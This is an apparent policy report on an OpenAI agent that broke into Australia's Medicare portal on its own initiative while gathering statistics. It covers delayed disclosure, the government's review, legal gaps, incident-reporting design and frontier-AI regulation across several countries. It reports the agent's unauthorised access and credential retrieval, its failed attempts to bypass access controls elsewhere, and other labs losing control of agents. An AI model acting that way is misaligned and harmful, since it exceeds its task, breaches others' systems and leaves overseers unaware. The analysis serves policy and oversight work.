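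OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42 am on Thursday 10 September, using an address the agency keeps for cyber security tips from the public. The email described a "security vulnerability", made clear that an OpenAI model had exploited it, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Staff checked the inbox once a day and did not open the email until 2.12 pm on Friday, almost 36 hours later.

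On Monday 14 September the agency's security team began checking whether the flaw was real, and Garrett McDonald, its chief information security officer, gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up" about "a potential vulnerability". The team confirmed the flaw on Tuesday 15 September and told the cyber security centre at the Australian Signals Directorate the same day.

The prime minister's office did not hear about the breach for another four days. Neither did the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who is supposed to bring agencies together in a major incident, or the Australian AI Safety Institute. The Guardian, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, reported that Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after the company had offered them. By then government staff were worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready.

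The warning could stall without anyone deciding that the incident was minor, because Services Australia's security team handled the email as a report of a website flaw. The team responded sensibly to such a report by confirming the flaw and starting to fix it. It mattered much more to people outside the team that an American company's AI had broken in on its own initiative. Albanese later called the effect on personal privacy "minor" but said that the incident was still serious.

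OpenAI had better contacts in Australia. Altman had met Marles, and the company had signed its memorandum with South Australia in August. Its security staff could have asked the colleagues who arranged the meeting and the memorandum for the right person to call.

### The rapid review

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) opened a review on the day Albanese announced the breach. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* asked for recommendations on reporting requirements, coordination within government, the obligations of AI companies, the adequacy of existing law, and the security of government networks. Services Australia, the AI Safety Institute, the Signals Directorate, the Office of AI and the National Cyber Security Coordinator took part. This gave the reviewers quick access to the people involved, but Services Australia and the Signals Directorate were helping to judge their own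 handling of the warning.

The government published 18 recommendations on 10 November, less than seven weeks later, and accepted all of them. It held back the review's findings that day, but the full document has since become public.

PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate but the company's cooperation since then constructive. The review's central finding is that the government's procedures for malicious cyber activity were well designed and tested but "not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind". Nobody was sure how new the incident was, so the government did not consider the wider policy and legal implications early enough.

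This explains the delay after 15 September better than the delay before it. Once Services Australia and the Signals Directorate both knew about the flaw, a procedure for alerting the centre of government when an AI agent acts on its own could have saved four days. But the agency lost the first five days to a daily inbox check, a weekend and confirming the flaw, which would probably have delayed its response to a human researcher's warning just as long.

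The review may also overrate the existing procedures. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) had earlier found that Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber security incidents were only "partly effective", and that the agency had only partly designed and implemented its procedures. The agency's weaknesses therefore went beyond a failure to anticipate AI agents.

The review recommends that officials work with a taskforce that OpenAI has set up for Australia and explore staff exchanges with frontier companies. It also recommends that the government keep encouraging these companies to do research, training and safety work in Australia, which it predicts will increase the country's leverage. Staff exchanges could fix the problem of not knowing whom to call, but they would still depend on the companies' goodwill.

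Other recommendations cover the government's own defences. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) lists AI training for agency staff, stronger basic security and fewer systems that anyone can reach from the internet. The AI Safety Institute is to consider what capacity it needs for research and testing. Agencies responsible for national crisis plans have until the end of 2026 to report on how AI could affect the hazards they plan for. In September, the government had already ordered departments to review the security of their outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

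The recommendation on reporting is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", so accepting it did not create a duty or set a date. Albanese went further in his announcement and promised to put mandatory protections into the AI bill planned for 2027. The duties under consideration include rapid notification of incidents.

### Existing law and an agent that nobody instructed

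Australian law makes it a crime to break into a computer system, including from abroad. But the basic offence, unauthorised access to restricted data, requires that a person intend to cause the access and know it is unauthorised. An AI agent is not a person in law, and the OpenAI staff who set the task had asked for statistics. Prosecutors could try to show that the company itself intended the access, for instance because its managers had permitted such access or its culture had tolerated it. That would be difficult if the managers did not know about the access until August. Prosecutors would also have to show that an access control protected the data, and The Record's finding about guest access would help the defence.

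The Guardian reported in November that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties over the breach. The review asks the Attorney-General's Department to consider a new offence for a company whose model causes harm if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* reports that Australia would be the first country to create criminal liability on those terms. Home affairs minister Tony Burke said a company should never be able to argue that it "didn't know the computer was loaded".

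Under such an offence, prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended the intrusion, and the two sides would instead argue about what counts as reasonable. OpenAI gave a model without full safeguards access to the live internet and did not notice the breach for weeks, which looks careless. Its lawyers could reply that even the UK's AI Security Institute had lost control of agents in its own tests. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the June incident would have broken the proposed laws.

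Australia already has a failure-to-prevent offence for foreign bribery, and a company can avoid liability by proving that it had adequate procedures. If the new offence also put the burden of proof on the company, OpenAI would have to disclose its training and monitoring records to defend itself. Prosecutors would have to obtain those records from overseas if they instead had to prove that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate.

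Privacy law helped even less. An organisation must notify the privacy commissioner and the people affected when someone gains unauthorised access to personal information it holds and serious harm is likely. Totals for groups of patients are not normally personal information. If the agent had taken patient records, the duty to notify would have fallen mainly on Services Australia, which did not know anything had happened.

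Australia's cyber-reporting rules have the same gap. They require infrastructure operators and government agencies to report attacks on their own systems, because in an ordinary hack only the victim can be expected to report it. In this case, the party behind the intrusion was a company with a security team, a legal department and a record of what its model had done. It could have told Australia in August, but no Australian reporting rule clearly required it to.

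Contracts do not fill this gap either, because OpenAI's agent came to the Medicare portal as a visitor to a public website rather than under a supply contract. A contract may work against a supplier, and Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, a law firm's note for Australian organisations, suggests that a client whose AI provider has compromised its systems consider using its contract to get information or a security audit.

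### Designing a duty to report

A reporting duty for AI incidents would have to bind the developer and specify what triggers a report, how soon it is due, who receives it, what it contains, who may see it, and what happens to a company that does not comply. The table gives one possible set of rules.

| Element | Possible rule | Effect in the Medicare case |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An agent enters or changes someone else's system without permission, even if it causes no harm and the model is unreleased | Covers the Medicare portal |
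| Deadline | First notice within 72 hours of staff having good reason to suspect a breach | Notice by about 15 August |
| Recipient | The affected body and a national contact point staffed day and night | The Signals Directorate hears a month earlier |
| Content | The model, its task, the systems and data it reached, what it left behind, and prompt corrections | Services Australia learns sooner about the credentials |
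| Confidentiality | Details of the flaw stay secret until repaired, then a public summary follows | Ministers and OpenAI work to an agreed date |
| Penalty | A large fine for a late, false or missing report | OpenAI is liable for the wait from mid-August |

The trigger for reporting is the hardest part to get right. California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the threshold in the state's reporting law, under which a loss of control over a model is reportable if it causes death or injury. The Medicare breach would not have met it either, and a rule based on personal data would also have missed the breach. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief that the research institute GovAI published six days before Albanese revealed the breach, recommends that reporting laws cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, the setting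 in which the Medicare incident occurred.

But a very broad reporting trigger could produce more reports than officials can handle. AI agents make enormous numbers of web requests, and websites refuse many of them for harmless reasons. In one borderline case, OpenAI's agents tried and failed to bypass access controls at the Institute of Health and Welfare, and obtained statistics that appear to have been public. OpenAI decided this fell below its disclosure threshold, which it has not published. A law could require a full report when an agent gets past access controls and a regular summary of serious failed attempts. Officials would then see a pattern of attempts against one agency without opening a case for each.

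If a law had required OpenAI to report the breach within 72 hours of documenting it, Australia would have learned of it about 26 days sooner, but still 58 days after it happened. Most of the delay came from OpenAI not knowing what its own agent had done. A reporting law therefore also needs to require developers to monitor agents while they run. With such monitoring, the same 72-hour limit could have brought a warning in June.

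Short deadlines also force companies to report before they understand what happened, so early reports will contain mistakes. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. On 29 September it said publicly that the model had retrieved some. An agency that thinks its credentials are safe has less reason to replace them quickly. Waiting four weeks had not prevented the error, so the better remedy is an early notice with a duty to correct it. GovAI also wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve. The agent's logs could settle the dispute over how much of its access the Medicare site allowed.

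OpenAI notified the four Australian bodies on three dates over two weeks. Each could see only its own part of the problem, and two of them belonged to state governments. A single national contact point would have learned at once that one company's agents had reached several public systems in the same month. It would need a written rule for passing such reports on, or they could stall there as the email did at Services Australia. A common international reporting form would also help, since OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. The UK, for example, does not yet have mandatory incident reporting. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists this among ten gaps in the British approach.

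Companies will be more candid if a report cannot easily be used against them. The review suggests protections like Australia's existing "Limited Use" rules, which restrict what agencies may do with information that a hacked organisation gives them about an attack. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that these protections could extend to near misses. The protections should cover the contents of a report made promptly and honestly, but a regulator should still be free to gather its own evidence and punish late reporting.

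Penalties can backfire if they apply only to what a company knows. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach when it chose to search its old records, and a company facing heavy fines for whatever it finds might decide not to search. A duty to monitor reduces that temptation by making it an offence not to look. The size of the fine also matters. AI researcher Toby Walsh told the Guardian that these companies are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough", and he wants their leaders to be criminally liable. Criminal liability would be a stronger deterrent if Australia could enforce it against executives who live in California.

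## National laws that bind foreign developers

Australia needs a law to make foreign companies report breaches or give testers access to their models, and that law has to cover developers whose staff and computers are mostly in the United States. The EU and South Korea already have laws on advanced models that apply to foreign companies. Japan's law has no penalties. Australia has announced a law but not passed it, and the UK and Canada have no law aimed at frontier models.

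### The parts of such a law

A national law that binds foreign developers needs a link that brings them under the country's jurisdiction, a test for which models or companies it covers, a set of duties, and a penalty.

A national law can apply to a foreign developer because of its sales in the country, its users there, a local office, or harm its product does there. Sales and users are the usual links for online services. A local office is the easiest link to prove, but a company can close it. Harm reaches furthest, because it can cover a company that does no business in the country. British Columbia's privacy commissioner relied on a similar link against Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company that had collected photographs of the province's residents from the internet. Clearview had stopped selling to Canadian customers and argued that the province's law did not apply to it.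 In December 2024, the province's Supreme Court upheld the commissioner's order.

A law on models sold in Australia would not have covered the Medicare breach, because OpenAI had not released the model. A law that applied to companies doing business in Australia, and to everything they run, would have covered it.

Legislators can define which models a law covers by the computing power used to train them, by what they can do, or by the size of the company that develops them. Computing power is a popular criterion because a developer can calculate it before training ends, whereas it has to test a finished model to learn what the model can do.

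National laws can require foreign developers to do as little as publish a safety policy or as much as delay a release until a regulator is satisfied. The penalty for breaking these laws can be a fixed fine, a share of the company's worldwide revenue, or an order to stop offering the service.

### Australia's plan of 10 November 2026

Albanese announced on 10 November that Australia would legislate safety and security standards for all frontier AI companies operating in the country and set up a "targeted" regulator to enforce them, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). He justified the plan partly by the need for public consent, saying that "social licence slipped" in countries without standards, as quoted in So's *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (2026).

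The government listed six duties. Each leaves an important choice to the bill.

| Duty on the company | What the bill still has to settle |
|---|---|
| Keep security controls at every stage of development and deployment | Whether this covers models that the company runs only inside its American offices |
| Identify and manage serious risks from its models | Which risks count, and who decides that a risk is too high |
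| Notify the government rapidly of incidents | The deadline, and whether near misses count |
| Allow independent evaluation of its models | Whether testers get access before release and with safeguards off |
| Publish and maintain a safety and security framework | Whether the regulator can reject a weak one |
| Comply with updated standards as the technology changes | Whether the regulator can change the standards without a new Act |

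ABC News reports that the duty to report incidents is meant to include what officials call "misaligned behavior", in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. That would cover an agent that breaks into a website on its own initiative. Home affairs minister Tony Burke wants such incidents reported "immediately", but the government has not specified a number of hours (White, *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*).

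None of the six duties, as announced, would let the regulator stop a release. The regulator could punish a company that refused to allow testing. If the tests went badly, it would have to argue that the company had failed to manage a serious risk.

The Australian AI Safety Institute would do the independent assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A legal right to test would give the institute something even its British counterpart lacks, but not the staff or computing power to use that right well. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the qualified testers and investigators were in the plan.

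The government has promised "significant" penalties without giving an amount. Olivia Shen, a national security and AI expert, told the news agency AAP that the planned digital duty of care for social media companies might be the benchmark, with fines of up to A$109.2 million. In The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026), she said a lower figure would look too lenient and a much higher one could deter investors. The rapid review of the Medicare breach also asked officials to consider criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance".

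None of this is law. The regulator cannot exist in its planned form until Parliament creates it, although some press reports in November described it as already established. In the Prime Minister of Australia's transcript *Press conference*, Albanese says that national AI laws "will be legislated by the Commonwealth early next year". Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* had reported in July that the government expected to introduce the bill in early 2027, a less ambitious target. The safety duties are to join rules on data centres and copyright in the same legislation, so a dispute over musicians' royalties could delay the incident-reporting rules. The government also lacks a Senate majority and will need votes from the Greens or the opposition.

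Australia may get tougher measures, because its joint select committee on AI has asked for them. In October the committee, which includes government and opposition members, recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety. It also recommended giving security agencies early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The committee's final report, published in November, makes more than 40 recommendations and discusses the proposed regulator. None of the recommendations is law yet, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

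Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, welcomed the standards but told the Australian Financial Review that the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain. She wants to attract the computers that train models and sees copyright licensing as the main barrier. She overstates the point, since a company with Australian customers already has something to lose, but a data centre is much harder to move than a sales office. OpenAI is involved in building a very large data centre on the edge of Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). A regulator could threaten the centre's permits or, if OpenAI owns part of it, seize assets to pay a fine.

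### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to foreign AI systems that affect users or markets in the country. It has a category for "high-performance" AI, which its implementing rules define as systems trained with a total of at least 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Operators of these systems may have to plan for risks and protect users throughout the system's life, and report the results to the science ministry. A draft notice also covered incident management and added risk-based criteria to the computing threshold, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*.

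Another set of duties covers "high-impact" AI, which means systems used in sensitive areas such as healthcare or hiring. These duties would apply to a hospital tool built on a small model. A very large general-purpose model would face the high-performance duties even if no hospital used it. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that a system can fall into both categories.

A large foreign company without a Korean office has to appoint a domestic representative, a person or firm in the country that the ministry can deal with. The US government's International Trade Administration lists three main thresholds, any one of which is enough:

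- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least one million Korean users a day over three months.

A company that the ministry has fined for ignoring an order may also need a representative. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that these thresholds exempt all but the largest technology companies. That criticism is fair for the law as a whole, but it matters less for frontier developers, because the largest companies build the frontier models.

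The small fines are a more serious weakness. The maximum is 30 million won, about $20,300, and there are no criminal penalties, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. In October 2026 OpenAI was spending more than the maximum fine every hour to search its old records for incidents. Chambers' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act* lists three grounds for a fine: failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a representative, and disobeying a corrective order. A developer that never wrote a risk plan would therefore be fined only if it then disobeyed a corrective order. The ministry also announced a guidance period before it starts imposing fines.

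The Korean government defends this as "minimum regulation", meant to get companies to comply without punishing them. Most large companies probably will comply, since openly breaking the law would damage their reputation and their chances of winning Korean government contracts. The approach offers much less protection when a developer has a lot to lose by complying, for example if the ministry ordered it to withdraw a popular model.

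Japan relies on cooperation even more. Its AI Promotion Act tells companies that develop or provide AI to cooperate with government measures, but has no computing threshold and no fines. Japanese companies often follow official guidance anyway because they deal with the same ministries for decades, but a foreign developer has less reason to. In October 2025 the Japanese government asked OpenAI not to let its video tool Sora 2 copy anime characters. OpenAI had already promised rights holders more control, so the episode does not show whether it would have complied with an unwelcome request.

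### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

Poland, Spain and the Netherlands have no leading frontier developer, but the strictest law on frontier models now in force, the EU AI Act, applies in all three. It covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Its duties for these models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

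The EU requires every provider of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. Open-weight models are exempt from some of these requirements. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

The Act adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, including by simulated attack, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model itself, and restrict its availability or withdraw it from the market.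 Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| | Australia (planned) | South Korea | Japan | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link | Operating in Australia | Effect on Korean users or markets | Developing or providing AI products and services | Placing a model on the EU market |
| Advanced models covered | Those of "frontier" companies, not yet defined in law | 10²⁶ operations, with further criteria | No special category | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations; Commission can add others |
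| Independent testing | Companies must allow it | Not among the main duties | None required | Commission can carry it out |
| Incident reports | Rapid notice to government | Incident management in the draft rules | None required | Serious incidents |
| Maximum fine | Not set | 30 million won | None | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |

The European Commission has sole power to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models. A Dutch minister who worries about a new OpenAI model can alert the Commission but cannot fine the company under these rules. In return, the Netherlands gets a regulator that enforces them across a market of about 450 million people, which no middle power could match alone.

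Developers' duties under EU law depend on placing a model on the European market, so a developer that never offers its model there can argue that the duties do not apply. When Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, for example, the Commission had a weaker legal claim to examine it than it would have had for a publicly released model.

### The United Kingdom and Canada in December 2026

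Neither the UK nor Canada has a law in force that requires frontier developers to report AI incidents or to let the government test their models.

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding regulation on the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and repeated the aim in the King's Speech that July, but no Act has followed. Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer, proposed a bill to create an AI authority, but it did not pass, and bills without government support rarely do. The measures Burnham announced at the end of November 2026 were not legislation.

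Supporters of the British approach argue that voluntary agreements have produced better testing than any law, and that a statute might lead companies to become guarded and involve their lawyers. That argument weakened when Anthropic withheld two models from the institute in September. A law that applied only when a developer refused access would preserve most of the existing cooperation.

Canada came closer to legislating. The lapsed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have allowed fines of up to C$25 million or 5 per cent of worldwide revenue for the most serious offences, a larger share of revenue than the EU's limit for general-purpose models. But it mainly covered high-impact uses of AI, and critics complained that it left most of the detail to later regulations. Solomon has not revived it, and the legislation he had tabled by November 2026 is mostly about privacy.

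Britain and Canada both have older laws that bind foreign AI companies. British privacy law allows fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide revenue, and the Online Safety Act allows up to 10 per cent. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has used existing powers to order OpenAI to hand over documents. But these laws cover personal data and harmful content, so they don't apply to a model's ability to break into a hospital's network until someone uses it to do so.

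### A model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations

The EU and South Korea can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. A common approximation for the computing power that training takes is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) that are active for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The total is 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

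A model trained with 6 × 10^25 floating-point operations uses six times the EU's compute threshold but only 60 per cent of South Korea's. In the EU, the developer has to notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks and report serious incidents. In South Korea, the high-performance duties do not apply to the developer, although other parts of the AI Basic Act might. To reach the Korean threshold, the developer would have to train the same model on about 33 trillion tokens instead of about 20 trillion.

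The Korean threshold is the total number of operations used in training, as Cooley and Baker Botts describe it. The Stimson Center gives it as operations per second, but that would measure a computer's speed, and a developer could then avoid the law by training more slowly.

Many important models fall between the two thresholds. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A law with the Korean threshold, such as California's 2025 statute, could therefore miss some of the most capable models in the world.

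Thresholds become outdated because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. Suppose they need half as much each year for a given ability. If a model took 10²⁶ operations to train, an equally capable one would take 5 × 10²⁵ a year later and about 6 × 10²⁴ after four years, which is below the EU threshold as well. Legislators could lower the number each year, but the law would then cover more and more models that nobody considers dangerous. The EU already has this problem. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and it is far weaker than models from 2026 that may have used no more.

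Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models had typically been too high. If outside experts cannot estimate the figure well, a regulator must either rely on what the developer declares or get a legal right to inspect its records.

Computing power is still useful as a first filter, because it is easy to apply and companies can learn early that they may have duties. The EU uses it this way. The Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk because of its abilities or reach, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model is not one. The Korean criteria may work differently. If a system has to meet both the computing threshold and the extra risk criteria, those criteria can exempt systems above the threshold but cannot bring in systems below it.

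Australia has not chosen a test for which developers its law would cover. Government documents define frontier AI as the most sophisticated models at the edge of current ability, which is too vague for a court deciding on a fine. Since the six duties fall on companies, a better approach might be for Parliament to cover any developer that has built at least one model above a set level of ability or spends more than a set sum on AI research, and apply the duties to all of its advanced models, including unreleased ones. Anthropic would then stay covered however efficiently it trained the next Claude. A new company with a very efficient method might escape coverage for a time, so the regulator would also need the power to add companies by name.

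### Enforcing the law abroad

A regulator that fines an American company may never collect the money, because American courts generally do not enforce other countries' fines. In October 2025 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for not answering its requests for information. 4chan, which had already sued Ofcom in an American court, refused to pay.

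Frontier developers are easier to pursue than 4chan because they have offices, corporate customers and government contracts abroad. A company that sells to a country's banks cannot easily ignore a judgment from that country's courts. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, fined the social media company X A$610,500 in 2023 for failing to properly answer questions about child abuse material. X fought the case and lost its appeal in July 2025, almost two years after the fine. A frontier developer might release several generations of models in that time.

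A Korean-style representative makes it easier to deliver an order but may have no assets for a court to seize. Australia could instead make a local subsidiary liable for its parent's fines, or require a deposit from companies that want to operate there. Either would make fines easier to collect, but would also make Australia a less attractive place to do business.

Governments can also block a service. In March 2023, Italy's privacy authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI shut off ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored it about four weeks later with clearer privacy information and new user controls. In February 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek withdrew its app from South Korean app stores at the privacy regulator's request, then restored it in April after making changes. These cases are the best evidence that a single middle power can change a foreign developer's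 conduct, though both were about privacy and neither required a costly change to the model.

Governments find it harder to threaten to block AI services as people come to depend on them. Italy blocked a chatbot that was four months old. A government that blocked a widely used one in 2026 would disrupt work at hospitals, software companies and probably its own departments. Blocking a service also doesn't prevent harm from outside the country. If Australia had blocked ChatGPT in May, OpenAI's agent could still have opened the public Medicare website in June. Nor does a block stop an open-weight model from running on computers that already have a copy.

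A developer can leave a country rather than comply with its laws. Shen argues that AI companies could abandon a small market such as Australia more easily than Europe. Meta partly withdrew from Canada in 2023, when it removed news from Facebook and Instagram there to avoid paying publishers under a new law, although Google kept news on its services and agreed to pay C$100 million a year. Social media companies objected strongly to Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s but kept operating there when it took effect in December 2025.

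The size of the fine affects whether a company stays. Suppose a developer earns $40 billion a year worldwide, including $8 billion from the EU and $600 million from Australia. A fine of 4 per cent of worldwide revenue would be $1.6 billion, which is about ten weeks of its EU revenue but more than two and a half years of its Australian revenue. The company might leave Australia rather than pay, and the government would lose both the money and its influence. The duty-of-care maximum of A$109.2 million would be much less likely to drive the developer out, but might also be too small to change its conduct. Repeated fines that grow while a breach continues would be a reasonable compromise, because they encourage the company to comply quickly without immediately making departure the cheapest choice.

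The US government may also step in on the company's side. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, which fell mostly on American companies. Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. That August Trump threatened tariffs against countries with digital taxes or rules that he considered discriminatory. In November 2025 South Korea promised in a trade statement with the United States that its digital laws would not discriminate against American companies. CCIA (2025), an American technology industry group, had pressed the Korean ministry writing the country's detailed AI rules to address "serious concerns" about transparency duties, impact assessments and the definition of high-impact systems.

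There is no proof that such pressure kept the Korean fines low, and the National Assembly passed the Act in December 2024, before Trump returned to office. But similar pressure could affect the Australian bill. A duty to allow independent evaluation before release might clash with the White House's wish to examine new American models first, as British testers found in September. Australia could reduce the risk by applying the same duties to Chinese developers and by accepting an evaluation that starts after the American one. Critics would say that accepting a later evaluation gives up too much, because testers might have only a few days with a model before its release.

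### One strict standard everywhere

Supporters of national laws reply that regulators rarely have to collect fines, because companies often find it cheaper to meet the strictest major market's standard everywhere than to offer a different version of a product in each country. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, called this the Brussels effect, after the EU's influence on products outside Europe. It is strongest when the market is too valuable to leave and the product is hard to split into national versions.

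Training a separate frontier model for each country is hard. A developer that removes dangerous biological knowledge from a model to satisfy the European Commission will probably not train a second version without that protection for Canada. Risks found in testing for the EU also exist everywhere else, and anyone can read a published safety framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, so much of what Australia wants should require little extra from them. OpenAI has said it will work with the Australian government on the legislation.

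Other duties are easy to limit to one country. A company can send an incident report to Brussels and nothing to Canberra. OpenAI already had duties under the EU Act in June 2026, but they did not get Australia an earlier warning about the Medicare portal. A company can also give only one country's testing institute access to a model, or promise to keep the model available only to that country's hospitals. It can even keep a whole product out of a market with strict rules, as Meta did with some of its AI features in Europe.

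Australia can rely on European law for much of the testing and documentation, and gains most from its own statute for duties owed specifically to Australia. The clearest example is a duty to notify Australia quickly of incidents. This is a small burden on an honest company, OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they would accept it, and neither is likely to leave the country to avoid it.

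## Cyber security rules for government and critical infrastructure

A law on developers does little to protect a hospital from an attacker who runs an open-weight model. But a government can make the hospital harder to break into without a developer's cooperation. The quickest way is to publish guidance, which organisations are free to ignore. A government can also give binding orders to its own agencies. It normally needs a statute to bind the companies and public bodies that run power, water, health and telecommunications services.

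Within days of the Mythos announcement, the Australian Signals Directorate published its first advice, on 9 April 2026, and Singapore's cyber agency published *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026), on 15 April. The British cyber security bill, by contrast, has been in development for more than five years.

### The guidance of 2026

On 22 June the leaders of the Five Eyes cyber agencies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) warned that frontier AI would transform both attack and defence within months. Their joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), asks company boards and executives to connect fewer systems to the internet, install security updates faster, deal with systems that vendors no longer support, tighten control over who can log in, and rehearse how they would respond to a breach. The agencies say these actions "are not new, but are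 now urgent". They also urge defenders to use AI, because attackers already do.

The Australian Signals Directorate gives more specific advice on AI-enabled attacks and sorts it by urgency. One immediate action is for boards to accept more brief outages of internet-facing services. Organisations usually test an update before installing it, since a faulty one can take a service down, but attackers with AI can turn a newly found flaw into a working attack within hours. Another immediate action is to fix flaws of every severity in those services quickly. Many security teams fix the worst flaws first and leave the rest for later, but an attacker can chain several minor flaws together to do serious damage.

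The directorate's short-term actions include dividing networks into segments and rehearsing how to block network traffic and reset every user's password. Automated systems may respond to an attack, but only in narrow ways that staff have approved in advance and can reverse. The medium-term actions include a suggestion to "consider" using AI to look for flaws.

*Frontier AI*, a guide by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), lists 15 actions and compares each with the government's existing security manual. Eleven correspond to controls in the manual. The other four have no matching control: automatically checking that systems have not drifted from their approved settings, and using AI to test software, assess systems and monitor them.

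That count supports the Five Eyes agencies' description of their own advice but understates the change in pace. The manual included patching long before Mythos, but having to patch automatically within hours changes the work of the people responsible for it.

| Measure | Common practice before 2026 | What the 2026 guidance adds |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Worst flaws first, after testing | All severities in internet-facing services, automatically where a bad patch is easy to undo |
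| Exposure to the internet | Remove services that nobody needs | Check every day what outsiders can reach |
| Unsupported systems | Replace them when the budget allows | Treat replacement or removal as much more urgent |
| Incident plans | Write and rehearse them | Practise cutting off traffic and resetting all passwords quickly |
| AI for defence | Optional, with few official rules | Use it under human supervision to find flaws and sort alerts |

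### Advisory 001-2026 and the case for using AI

Australia's Department of Home Affairs issued Policy Advisory 001-2026 to federal agencies on 26 May, the date given in KBI.Media's *Securing Identities, Privileges, And Access Paths Will Enable AI To Operate* (2026). The department's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era* (2026), which announced the advisory, warns of a "vulnerability storm" as frontier AI makes known flaws and neglected systems more dangerous. According to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, the advisory tells agencies they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models" to stay protected. It points them to the Essential Eight, the Australian Signals Directorate's list of basic measures such as patching and backups. New Zealand gave its agencies almost identical advice in *Cyber readiness in the frontier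 AI era*.

iTnews describes the advisory as mandatory. However, the Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Policy Advisories under the PSPF* calls such documents guidance to help agencies carry out the Protective Security Policy Framework, the government's security policy. The framework itself is binding on most federal departments, and it requires them to reach the second of three maturity levels for patching. The secretary of Home Affairs can also issue Directions that they must obey. One of these, in February 2025, made them remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, according to Mallesons' *The Protective Security Policy Framework has been updated* (2025). A government can therefore shut a foreign developer out of its own computers without passing a law or asking the developer for anything.

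Enforcement of the basics is weaker. Agencies assess their own compliance each year, according to the Department of Home Affairs. In 2024 only 15 per cent of federal agencies reached level two on all eight measures, down from 25 per cent a year earlier, partly because the Signals Directorate had tightened the requirements.

These results are the best argument for the advisory, because an agency that has not installed last month's patches gains little from a model that finds another hundred flaws. Agencies also could not have followed the opposite advice when the advisory came out, since Anthropic did not extend Mythos to Australia until a week later.

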